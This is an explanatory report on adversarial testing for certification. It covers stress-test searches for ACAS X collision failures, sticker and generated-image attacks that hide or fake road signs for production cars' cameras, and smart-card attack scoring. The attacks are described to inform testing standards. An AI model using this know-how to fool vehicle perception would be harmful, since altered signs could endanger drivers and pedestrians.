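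## Searching for failures in an aircraft collision-avoidance system

Airliners carry a computer that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed a new version, ACAS X, to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which has been in service since 1993. During development, researchers used a search algorithm to look for encounters in which ACAS X fails. The algorithm adapts to the system's responses, but anyone with the same software can replay each failure exactly.

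### How ACAS X chooses its advice

Both systems give pilots instructions called resolution advisories, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. An advisory might be "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" or "do not descend". The computers on the two aircraft exchange messages to avoid telling both pilots to climb or both to descend.

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. The designers of ACAS X instead treated the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of making a series of choices with incomplete information. For example, the computer receives the other aircraft's altitude only in steps of 25 feet and has to estimate how fast that aircraft is climbing.

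The designers assign a penalty to a near collision and smaller penalties to alerts and changes of advisory. They then use dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment the aircraft are closest, to calculate the penalty for each advisory at every combination of altitudes, climb rates and time remaining, and store the results in a table. In flight, the computer estimates how probable each situation is, weights the penalties in the table by those probabilities, and gives the advisory with the lowest total.

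Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 1. An alert is then worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a near collision by more than 0.1 percentage points. Some near collisions therefore remain by design, because preventing them would mean alerting pilots too often.

### From a standard to an approved product

RTCA, an American standards organisation, accepted ACAS X in September 2018 and published the standard for it, DO-385, that October. The first volume sets performance requirements and bench tests, and the second gives the algorithms. RTCA recommends standard test conditions because a measurement can depend on how the tester makes it, as happened with the crash dummy.

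A manufacturer then needs FAA approval for its own equipment under a Technical Standard Order, TSO-C219, in force since February 2020. *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), a presentation for the FAA, explains that the order classes a wrong or missing advisory as hazardous. Software that could cause either without warning the crew must meet Level B, the second strictest level of DO-178C, the standard for how developers write and check aviation software.

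Approval of ACAS X has been slow. By September 2023 the FAA had stopped taking applications for new TCAS equipment, but nobody had applied for approval of an ACAS X product, and European rules did not yet allow one. According to RTCA (2023), the European aviation regulator EASA asked in September 2022 for a corrected edition of the standard so that its planned rules could refer to a "clean" text. That edition, DO-385A, was out a year later.

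Pressure to adopt ACAS X grew after an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025. The NTSB, which investigated the accident, reported in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) that ACAS X gave better alerts than TCAS. The NTSB wants ACAS X in all aircraft that must now carry TCAS, but in June AIN (2026) described a mandate only as a possibility. A bill summarised by the House Armed Services Committee would first set up a committee to work out the requirement.

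### A search for the likeliest failure

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing in 2015, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. The method searches for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Almost any system will fail if the other pilot behaves strangely enough, so the method searches for the most likely failure, an approach Corso and colleagues call most-likely-failure analysis.

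The simulator models the aircraft, their sensors and their pilots, and runs a copy of ACAS X on each aircraft. The pilots' intended turns, climbs and descents come from a statistical model that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built from radar records of American airspace. Ordinary simulation draws these maneuvers at random each second, but in a stress test the search algorithm chooses the outcome of each draw, acting as the adversary in a decision process of up to 50 one-second steps.

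The algorithm learns from a reward. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define it as

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a near collision} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p & \text{at each earlier step} \end{cases}$$

*R*<sub>E</sub> is a fixed bonus, *d* is the closest distance between the aircraft, and *p* is the probability density of the manoeuvres drawn at that step, which measures how typical they are. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in a near collision, the most likely one gets the highest total reward.

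One of the failures found has a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the natural logarithm of that density adds about −40 to its reward. A run in which the aircraft miss each other by 600 feet loses 600 points for the distance alone. The search therefore ranks even a very unlikely collision above a wide miss, and only then looks for likelier collisions.

The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of the choices it has tried:

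1. **Choose.** At each step already in the tree, the algorithm either tries a new draw or repeats an old one.
2. **Extend.** When it reaches a step that is not in the tree, it adds that step.
3. **Finish at random.** It leaves the rest of the encounter to ordinary random draws.
4. **Learn.** It passes the total reward back to every choice that led there.

When it repeats an old draw, it takes the one with the highest value of

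$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}}$$

Here *Q* is the average reward that followed the draw, *N* is the number of visits to that step and *n* is the number of times the algorithm has tried the draw. The second term favours draws that have been tried less often, and the constant *c* sets how strongly. With the settings for two aircraft, 2,000 runs allow about 320 different draws for the first second of an encounter. The search returns to the promising draws and rarely retries the rest.

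### Replaying a failure from its seeds

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with hidden internal state. A tree search has to return to earlier moments in an encounter to try alternatives, but it couldn't do so by restoring the program's state, because that state was inaccessible.

Lee and colleagues solved this with random seeds. The same seed always produces the same "random" numbers, so the algorithm chooses a seed for each second instead of the manoeuvre itself. To return to second 20, it restarts the encounter and reuses the first 20 seeds.

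Each failure can thus be specified by a starting position and a list of at most 50 seeds. A second laboratory with the same simulator and the same version of ACAS X can replay it without rerunning the search or knowing how the search worked. The authority can therefore show the same failure as often as it likes, unlike a single failure in a car test, which the car maker can blame on the light or the track.

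The list of seeds is less useful once the designers change ACAS X. If the new version gives different advice at second 20, the aircraft move differently, and the remaining seeds may produce different manoeuvres. A replay without a failure is therefore weak evidence that a fix worked. Storing the pilots' intended manoeuvres as well as the seeds would let the tester test the new version with the same intentions.

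A replay also repeats any error in the simulator, as with the simulators that makers use under Regulation 185.

### What the searches found

The first study searched encounters between two aircraft and between three. *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, later ran two simulators side by side from the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS. It rewarded the search for making ACAS X fail while TCAS succeeded. The 2018 paper also searched for cases where TCAS failed and ACAS X succeeded.

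| Search | Starting positions | Runs from each | Near collisions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 28, from 10 starting positions |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 39, from 22 starting positions |

Many of the failures depended on timing. The simulated pilots take five seconds to respond to a first advisory and three seconds to respond to a change. In one encounter, ACAS X issued a climb advisory to one pilot, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted. The pilot then began climbing towards the other aircraft from below. ACAS X reversed the advisory, but the three-second delay left too little time, and the aircraft nearly collided 36 seconds into the encounter.

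Other failures are less informative about ACAS X. In some, a pilot flew hard against the advisory for five seconds before obeying it. In others, two aircraft were about to pass safely at different heights when one suddenly swerved towards the other. Lee and colleagues note that real pilots would have received an earlier traffic alert, which the simulator leaves out, so these cases are even rarer than the model predicts. For the comparison with TCAS, they added a penalty to stop the search from returning more cases of pilots flying against their advisories, because the developers already knew about that problem.

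The most serious finding involved three aircraft. ACAS X decides which aircraft climbs and which descends for one pair at a time, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. Each pilot then received an advisory to hold the same vertical rate, and the aircraft converged without gaining any vertical separation. This is a fault in the logic rather than an unlucky manoeuvre, and it can occur even when every pilot follows the advisories.

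With the same computing time, up to about 40 minutes per search, plain random simulation found no near collisions from the 100 two-aircraft starting positions. This is good evidence that the search is more efficient. But random simulation does find failures when it covers far more encounters. In about six million simulated encounters, ACAS X had a near collision in roughly one of every 5,700 and TCAS in one of every 4,600.

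Those larger evaluations also included sensor noise and altimeter errors, according to the 2015 paper. The stress tests gave ACAS X perfect sensors and varied only what the pilots did, so they could not have found a near collision caused by a bad altimeter reading. They also could not have reproduced the 2006 collision over Brazil that Maggard describes, in which one crew had not noticed that their transponder and TCAS were off.

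Lee and colleagues call it reassuring that the search found 39.3% more near collisions when it targeted TCAS than when it targeted ACAS X. But each search returned its ten best runs, which could be near-copies of each other, so counting starting positions is fairer. That count favours ACAS X by 22 to 10. If both systems were equally easy to break, a split at least that uneven would arise about 5% of the time.

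The random simulations are better evidence that ACAS X is safer overall. Across three sets of encounters, it had between 17% and 54% fewer near collisions than TCAS. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, cited a reduction of about 20% when it added ACAS X to its international standards. The differential search is more useful for showing where ACAS X is worse. It tends to alert later than TCAS, which spares pilots unnecessary warnings but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast.

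### Design aid or certification evidence?

The 2015 paper presents the search as a design aid that would inform later versions of ACAS X. In 2018, Lee and colleagues wrote that their results "contributed to the certification case of ACAS X", which led RTCA to accept it. They also described the comparison with TCAS as one of several tools the FAA used to validate the system's safety.

The results therefore served both purposes, but only if certification is understood in a limited sense. They helped to support the adoption of a shared design, but were not used to pass or fail any manufacturer, and the studies set no acceptance criterion that ACAS X had to meet. Lee and colleagues also do not say how much weight RTCA gave these results compared with the millions of random encounters.

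The studies do not trace any specific design change to a failure that the search discovered. The developers already knew about the three-aircraft fault, and the teams for both ACAS X and TCAS were working on it. The search found the fault without being directed to it, which is a good sign for the method but doesn't show that the search made ACAS X safer. For the sudden swerves, Lee and colleagues discuss making ACAS X intervene earlier, but note that this would increase the number of alerts.

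DO-385 publishes the algorithms, which allows a useful division of labour. Researchers can attack the common design once, at length and with an adaptive adversary, and each manufacturer then only has to show, with fixed bench tests, that its equipment behaves as the standard requires. Car makers have no common driving software, so an authority would have to repeat the long search for every maker. Even in aviation, the search may not cover every design, because RTCA allows some alternatives if the maker shows equivalent performance. An alternative design could have different rare failures that the original search could not have found.

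### What the search cannot establish

The 18 failures in 100 searches give an attack success rate, meaning how often a search finds a failure. They don't give the failure rate in ordinary flight because the search, unlike importance sampling, doesn't reweight its results to reflect ordinary traffic.

Knowing the likeliest failure doesn't establish the failure rate either. Suppose the likeliest path to a collision has a one-in-a-million probability, and 10,000 other paths each have a probability of one in ten million. The total risk is then about one in 1,000, and the path that the search reports contributes almost none of it. The published likelihoods are also densities, not probabilities, so they can be used to rank similar encounters but can't be added up to give a risk.

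Lee and colleagues say the other 82 searches may have found no near collision because there was none to find or because the algorithm missed it, so the results don't establish that ACAS X is safe from those starting positions. Mathematical proof can rule out failures altogether, but other teams have applied it to ACAS X only with simplified models of the aircraft, the pilots or the system itself.

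The choice of search algorithm can affect the results. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues tested a version of ACAS X for small drones and found that a newer learning algorithm performed significantly better than tree search. In *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) report that an adversary trained against that version produced a failure rate of 97%. This rate cannot be compared with the earlier 18% because the aircraft, response delay and definition of a near collision all differ.

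The reward adds a distance to a logarithm, so even measuring the distance in metres instead of feet would change how the search weighs closeness against likelihood. Published descriptions of the reward also differ. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) gives an infinite penalty for any ACAS X run without a near collision and no credit for coming close. Lee and colleagues had warned in 2015 that such a penalty makes the search little better than random, because it doesn't distinguish between misses. A laboratory working from the 2020 description might well find no failures and conclude that the system was sound.

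An authority could prescribe the simulator, the algorithm, its settings, the computing budget and the random seeds, but a maker could then run the same search in advance and fix only the failures it found. It seems better to let any laboratory search however it likes, and to count a failure if it can be replayed on the approved simulator and the pilots' behavior stays within agreed limits. A pass would still mean only that nobody had found such a failure yet.

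### Rules for machine learning in aircraft

The ACAS X table is computed from a model that its designers wrote down, and it does not change in flight. A neural network that recognises a runway from camera images instead learns its function from examples. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) contrasts such learned functions with conventional ones, which engineers write from requirements. Aviation certification depends heavily on tracing each piece of software back to a requirement, and nobody can do that for the individual numbers inside a network.

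In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable, so that small changes in the input do not disrupt the output, and robust, so that it keeps working in adverse conditions. The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out principles for AI safety, not test procedures. Neither document gives a common pass mark for an adversarial search. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a report in the US Department of Transportation's library, evaluates the available verification methods and still finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. It came out in June 2026 but covers work that ended in September 2024.

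The main industry standard is also unfinished. The engineering society SAE and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, set up a joint committee in 2019. Their standard, ARP6983/ED-324, covers how to develop and check aircraft systems that contain machine learning. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, SAE International (2025) expected to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft in December 2026, with a target of 31 December.

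A trained network whose parameters are fixed can usually be made to give the same output for the same input. EUROCAE's description of AI systems as "fundamentally non-deterministic", which would make replay difficult, is therefore too sweeping. Adaptive stress testing also needs no access to the network's internals. Modelling the environment is harder. Lincoln Laboratory could learn from radar records how often pilots turn and climb, but testing a camera system would require similar figures for haze, glare, worn runway paint and many other conditions. Without them, the search could not be used to separate likely failures from very unlikely ones.

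EUROCAE plans a separate report on information security for AI systems, also due on 31 December, so deliberate attacks may be covered in a different document from ordinary robustness. Its reports on example uses and on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind some control systems, are due in June 2027. Even if the standard appears on time, applicants will wait about six months for the examples.

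## Altered road signs tried on production cars

A printed sticker on a road sign can mislead a car's camera system, but its effect can depend on the light, the distance and the car. Such an attack may therefore be harder to repeat than a simulated near collision between aircraft, which another laboratory can replay from a list of random seeds. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested altered signs on four production cars. A person still drives these cars, and the camera system only displays the signs it detects. An automated driving system (ADS) would have to detect signs and act on them.

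### How stickers mislead a camera

A sign-recognition model is a neural network, trained on labelled photographs, that turns the pixels in a picture into a score for each kind of sign. Changing one pixel hardly affects the scores, but many small changes that shift them in the same direction can give the wrong sign the highest score, even when a person would still read the sign easily. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example. A physical adversarial example is a real object, such as a sign with stickers on it, that causes the same error when viewed through a camera. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) explains that physical examples often need larger alterations because they have to keep working as distance, angle and light change.

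People and models also rely on different parts of a sign. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated pictures based on a stop sign with one feature left out. When they left out the word "STOP", people recognised a stop sign in 19% of the pictures and the model recognised one in 82%.

*The Outline of Deception* credits Eykholt and colleagues with the first study of how well traffic sign classifiers resist altered signs, which used black and white stickers. Later researchers worked on hiding attacks, which stop a system from detecting a real sign, and appearing attacks, which make it detect a sign that isn't there. Attackers seldom have a carmaker's software, so an attack's practical threat depends on whether a pattern developed on an openly available model also works on other models.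 Three hiding attacks, known as RP<sub>2</sub> (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), had done so in physical tests, with reported success rates of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%.

Almost all earlier studies of altered road signs used academic models. Only two tried a production car, and each tested one car model and ran each attack once.

### Four cars on a car-park roof

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They list five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), one of which is a decoy to protect the makers' identities. Car 1 recognises stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 recognise speed limits, and Car 2 recognises both.

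None of the three earlier teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks by following the papers and consulting the original researchers. On the models each team had designed its attack for, the rebuilt RP<sub>2</sub> and FTE came within three percentage points of their published success rates. The rebuilt SIB succeeded 84.5% of the time, against a published 60.5%. A second laboratory working from a paper can therefore produce a noticeably different attack.

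The team attacked a stop sign and a 25 mph sign, making two versions of each attack, one using the open model YOLO v5 and one using Faster R-CNN. They drove each car towards the sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, on the roof of an empty car park. They tested only on sunny afternoons, when a light meter read between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. Every car recognised the unaltered signs in all three runs.

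| Attack and model used to build it | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, 25 mph | Car 3, 25 mph | Car 4, 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP<sub>2</sub>, YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RP<sub>2</sub>, Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | **3 of 3** | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SIB, YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | **3 of 3** | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
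| FTE, YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FTE, Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The published rates also poorly predicted which attacks would work. RP<sub>2</sub> had the lowest published rate but hid the stop sign from Car 2 every time, while FTE had the highest and never hid anything. Wang and colleagues suggest that the maker of Car 2 may have tuned it to avoid false alarms or may use an older recognition model, but they could not check without access to the software.

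With only three runs, three successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with a rate as high as 63%. Wang and colleagues argue that they can't calculate statistical significance for a single combination because its results never varied, but the zero-failure formula covers that case. The stronger evidence is that none of the 30 combinations gave a mixed result, which suggests that these cars respond consistently while conditions stay the same.

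More runs would have made the lighting impossible to control. Three runs with each of 14 signs took over two hours per car. At that pace, 299 runs with one sign would take about 14 hours, or five sunny afternoons between 1 pm and 4 pm. An indoor track would solve this, but nobody knows how well its lamps would substitute for sunlight.

The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is too high because it counts every car sold by all five brands, including the decoy, which was not tested. If the decoy is the Toyota, the four tested brands made up only about 19%. The team also tested only one model per brand, which may not represent the brand's other models.

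### Cars that remember the sign

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it an ordinary sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there, but Car 1 never did.

The car stores a sign's type and location until it passes that location, a behaviour the team calls spatial memorisation. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

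With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work in every view the camera gets on the approach, because a single correct detection defeats it. An appearing attack has to work only once. If the camera gets ten independent views and an attack has a 90% chance of success in each, the chances for the whole approach are

$$\text{hiding: } 0.9^{10} \approx 35\% \qquad \text{appearing: } 1 - 0.1^{10} \approx 99.99999999\%$$

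If the ten views in an approach were independent, a false sign that fools the camera in only 20% of views would register at least once in 89% of approaches. Real views are not independent, since a sticker that works at 20 metres will probably work at 19. If an attack with a 90% success rate per view always worked in either all ten views or none, it would succeed in 90% of approaches, whether it hid a sign or created a false one. The true figure for hiding therefore lies between 35%, the result for independent views, and 90%.

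Memory is probably only part of the reason the attacks failed. All six stop-sign attacks failed on Car 1, which has no such memory, and two attacks succeeded on Car 2, which does.

### Scoring the model and scoring the car

Researchers usually score an attack on the recognition model alone, by averaging its success over many video frames. Wang and colleagues show in their conference slides how misleading this score can be. If an attack always fails during one half of the car's approach to the sign and always succeeds during the other, it scores 50%. On a car that remembers signs it has detected, the real success rate would be 0% for an attack that hides a sign and 100% for one that makes a false sign appear.

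They propose two replacement scores, SysHA for hiding and SysAA for appearing:

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)} \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

The tester divides the distance *d*, over which the model can normally detect the sign, into *n* equal stretches and measures the attack's success rate *f*<sub>i</sub> in each. The car travels at speed *v* and needs time *t* to memorise a sign, so it has *d*/(*vt*) chances to do so, spread evenly over the stretches. The formulas multiply the probabilities of success, or of failure, over all the chances.

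Wang and colleagues printed the three hiding attacks, filmed them outdoors at up to 30 metres, and calculated both scores.

| Hiding attack | On its own model: component score | On its own model: SysHA | On six other models: component score | On six other models: SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP<sub>2</sub> | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

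The new scores can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On SIB's own model, its hiding attack had about three times the component score of its appearing attack. With memory included, the appearing attack scored higher, at 87.6% against 45.1%, and on the other six models it scored 64.2% against 12.4%. A design change that had raised another appearing attack's component score by 22% raised its SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

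These are better guides than plain averages, but a certifier couldn't yet rely on them. Wang and colleagues averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorising times of 0.05 to 1 second, because they know only that the cars they tested need a second or less. The published figure for SIB is 45.1%, but applying the SysHA formula to SIB's measured rates on its own model gives about 74% for a car that needs one second at 35 mph, and 0.02% for one that needs 0.05 seconds at 25 mph.

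The formula also casts doubt on the rooftop results, because a slower car gets more chances to detect the sign. With a one-second memorising time, a 30-metre approach and stickers that prevent detection 90% of the time at each chance, the sign would stay hidden in 24% of approaches at 5 mph but 75% at 25 mph. The car park's speed limit may therefore have made the cars look more resistant than they would be on a street.

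A car that misses a sign may still drive safely. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks caused over 70% misdetection in the recognition model but had no effect once tracking, planning and control were also running. A certifier has to decide whether the acceptance criterion applies to the recognition model, the sign shown on the display or the car's driving, since one sticker could cause the model to fail while the display stays correct and the driving is unchanged.

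### False signs and scratched lenses

The 2024 study tested only hiding attacks on real cars, although its analysis implied that appearing attacks would be more dangerous. In 2025, Ma and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that study, tested appearing attacks on production cars from two leading brands. They used an image generator to make pictures that look like advertisements or street art but register as signs.

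The researchers drove each car past the pictures ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, while an observer in the back seat watched the displays. After each run they moved the car away and made sure its memory had cleared. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs. This result fits the prediction about memory, but it doesn't show that attacks improved between the two studies, because the task was easier and the cars may have been different.

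The observer recorded what the car displayed but not whether it braked. In a simulator, a false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three older attacks never made it stop. The pictures were also more noticeable than the comparison with street art suggests. Of 121 people, 21% mistook them for the real sign, but only 41% thought they were likely to appear in daily life.

Other recent physical tests used scale models or smaller vehicles. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports covering a 1:18 scale car with printed film to keep detectors from recognising it. The film's success rates against three families of detector were 66% to 73%, lower than in simulation, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. *Beyond Crash* (2026) includes trials on a small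 self-driving car and argues for judging attacks by their effect on driving rather than on single frames.

An attacker can also target the camera instead of the signs. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) sorts physical attacks on cameras into those that alter the scene, those that shine light into the camera, and those that alter the camera itself. Its own attack is a small scratch on the front of the camera. The scratch stays with the car, and a test built around road signs would miss it.

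### What a standard would have to fix

The results on Car 2 varied with the sign and with the model used to build the stickers, so a certification test for resistance to "altered signs" would have to specify at least the sign and the model.

| Detail | Reason to fix it |
|---|---|
| Sign | Two stickers hid the stop sign from Car 2, but none hid the 25 mph sign |
| Pattern | RP<sub>2</sub> worked on Car 2 when built on one open model and failed when built on the other |
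| Printer and material | One image file can produce prints with different colours and glare |
| Light | Ma and colleagues' false stop sign worked on the model 85% of the time in sun and 48% at night |
| Distance | RP<sub>2</sub> hid the sign from its own model in 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres and 100% at 25 to 30 metres |
| Speed | A slower car gets more chances to detect the sign |
| Memory | A detection in one run can carry over into the next |
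| Software version | The maker of Car 2 knows about both successful attacks and may have changed the software |

Giving every laboratory identical signs is tedious but possible. An authority could order one batch of printed signs, check their colours with an instrument and distribute them, much as NHTSA controls its crash dummies.

The more difficult problem is that passing a test against one attack may not predict how a car handles the next. In Ma and colleagues' simulated comparison, SIB's 2019 false stop sign succeeded 98.6% of the time on the model it was built for and no more than 20.4% of the time on seven others. Their 2025 pattern succeeded at least 42% of the time on all eight. A certificate based on the 2019 pattern would have given a buyer almost no information about resistance to the 2025 one. A maker could also tune its model to the published stickers.

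Keeping the patterns secret would help only for a while, because an authority that refuses approval would probably have to show the maker which sign its car missed. As with the aircraft searches, a more durable rule might let any laboratory look for failures within agreed limits. The limits could cap how much of the sign stickers cover and require that most people still read it correctly. A failure would count if a second laboratory printed the pattern and got the same result. In the United States, relying on people to read the sign could conflict with the Sixth Circuit's requirement that tests use instrument readings rather than opinions. A pass would also depend on how hard the laboratories had searched for failures, and smart-card certifiers score an attacker's effort for this reason.

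### Cybersecurity, safety or neither?

*UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval. Before approval, the maker must have a certified cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, protect against them and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing". The approval authority or its technical service then tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, concentrating on the high risks. The authority must refuse approval if the maker's testing was inadequate. After approval, the maker reports at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work.

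The regulation sets no standard attack, number of attempts or pass mark. Each authority chooses its own methods and minimum performance levels, and must share them with the others at least 14 days before first using them to grant an approval. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022), for example, issued its own procedures and criteria. If authorities disagree about a method, a UN working party has to agree on a common interpretation. This could make verdicts more consistent over time, but two laboratories could still run different tests.

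ISO/SAE 21434 is the matching industry standard for cybersecurity engineering. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the British government's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the regulation's requirements as mapping closely to the standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's guidance on interpreting the regulation also follows the standard's final version. The standard sets out a process for finding threats, rating the risks, setting security goals and checking that the design meets them. It doesn't prescribe particular technical solutions, so it has no standard sticker test either.

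It is unclear whether Regulation 155 covers altered road signs. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a sticker on a sign doesn't touch any component of the car. Its list of threats includes interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, but the example given is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor, and the list doesn't mention cameras or road signs. For physical manipulation, the regulation prescribes preventing and detecting unauthorised access, which makes sense for a scratched lens but not for an altered sign, because the attacker never goes near the car.

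Altered signs could reasonably be included anyway, because the maker must consider "any other relevant risk" besides those listed and find another protection where the listed one isn't enough. An authority could therefore ask what happens when someone alters a stop sign, and a maker could answer by checking the camera against a map. But an authority that never asked would not obviously be breaking the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the amendments under discussion in spring 2026 mostly concern vehicles built in stages, separately approved components and risks from fleet operators.

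American guidance is clearer but voluntary. NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) asks manufacturers to consider the risks of sensor manipulation, such as "road sign modification", as quoted in Upstream's *NHTSA Updates US Cybersecurity Guidelines for Vehicles*.

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) connects these attacks to the safety of the intended functionality, a branch of safety engineering that deals with systems that work as designed but still can't handle a situation. A car that misreads a sign with stickers on it may also misread one with graffiti or snow on it, and an authority could also test for that under safety rules, without assuming an attacker.

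*Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) points out that vehicle safety standards do not assume an attacker. Safety engineers weight a hazard by how often it occurs. A pattern designed to fool a camera almost never occurs by accident, but once someone prints it, it could quickly become common at the junctions where that person puts it up. A safety case under Regulation 185 could leave such signs to the cybersecurity assessment, while the cybersecurity assessor treats them as a weakness in perception. The car could then be approved without anyone having tested it against such a sign.

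## Scored attacks on smart cards and face recognition

A skilled attacker with enough time and money can break almost any chip, so refusing to certify products with known attacks would rule out nearly all of them. Laboratories that test bank cards and passports instead estimate how much effort each attack takes, and a product passes if every attack they find takes more than a set amount. Certifiers of face and fingerprint recognition use a simpler method, trying a fixed number of fakes and counting how many the system accepts. Certifiers already issue certificates based on both kinds of test.

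### Scoring an attack

The Common Criteria are international rules for evaluating the security of IT products. ISO/IEC 15408 contains the criteria, and ISO/IEC 18045 describes the evaluation method. A maker pays a licensed laboratory to evaluate its product, and a certification body supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate. The evaluation includes a vulnerability analysis, in which the laboratory looks for weaknesses in the product and tries to exploit them.

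This analysis has five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At the first two, the product must resist an attacker with "basic" attack potential, and at the third, an attacker with "enhanced-basic" potential. The draft standard *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026) lists the attack potential for the fourth level as "moderate" and for the fifth as "high".

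Attack potential is a score. Common Criteria's general method, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), has a scoring table, but laboratories score attacks on smart cards with a special one in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The laboratory scores every attack in two phases, identification and exploitation, and adds the results. Identification covers inventing the attack and showing that it works. Exploitation covers repeating it on another card, and the laboratory assumes that a different attacker does this from written instructions.

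Suppose a laboratory fires a laser at a bank card's chip just as the chip checks the PIN, and the chip skips the check. The maker then redesigns the chip so that it usually destroys its own data when it detects the laser. The points in this invented example are as follows.

| Factor | Points available (identification, exploitation) | Original card | Redesigned card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0–6, 0–10 | Under a month, then under a day: 3 + 3 | Over a month, then under a week: 5 + 4 |
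| Expertise | 0–7, 0–6 | Expert, then proficient: 5 + 2 | Expert both times: 5 + 4 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0–9, 0–5 | Documents under a confidentiality agreement, then none: 2 + 0 | The same: 2 + 0 |
| Cards used up | 0–3, 0–6 | Under 30, then under 10: 1 + 0 | Under 100, then under 30: 2 + 2 |
| Equipment | 0–7, 0–8 | Laser workstation: 3 + 4 | The same: 3 + 4 |
| **Total** | | **14 + 9 = 23** | **17 + 14 = 31** |

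A score of 16 to 20 means the card resists a basic attacker, 21 to 24 an enhanced-basic one, 25 to 30 a moderate one, and 31 or more a high one. A score below 16 earns no rating. The easiest attack determines the card's rating, so the original card could get a certificate at AVA_VAN.3 but not at AVA_VAN.5, the usual level for bank card chips, which the redesigned card just reaches.

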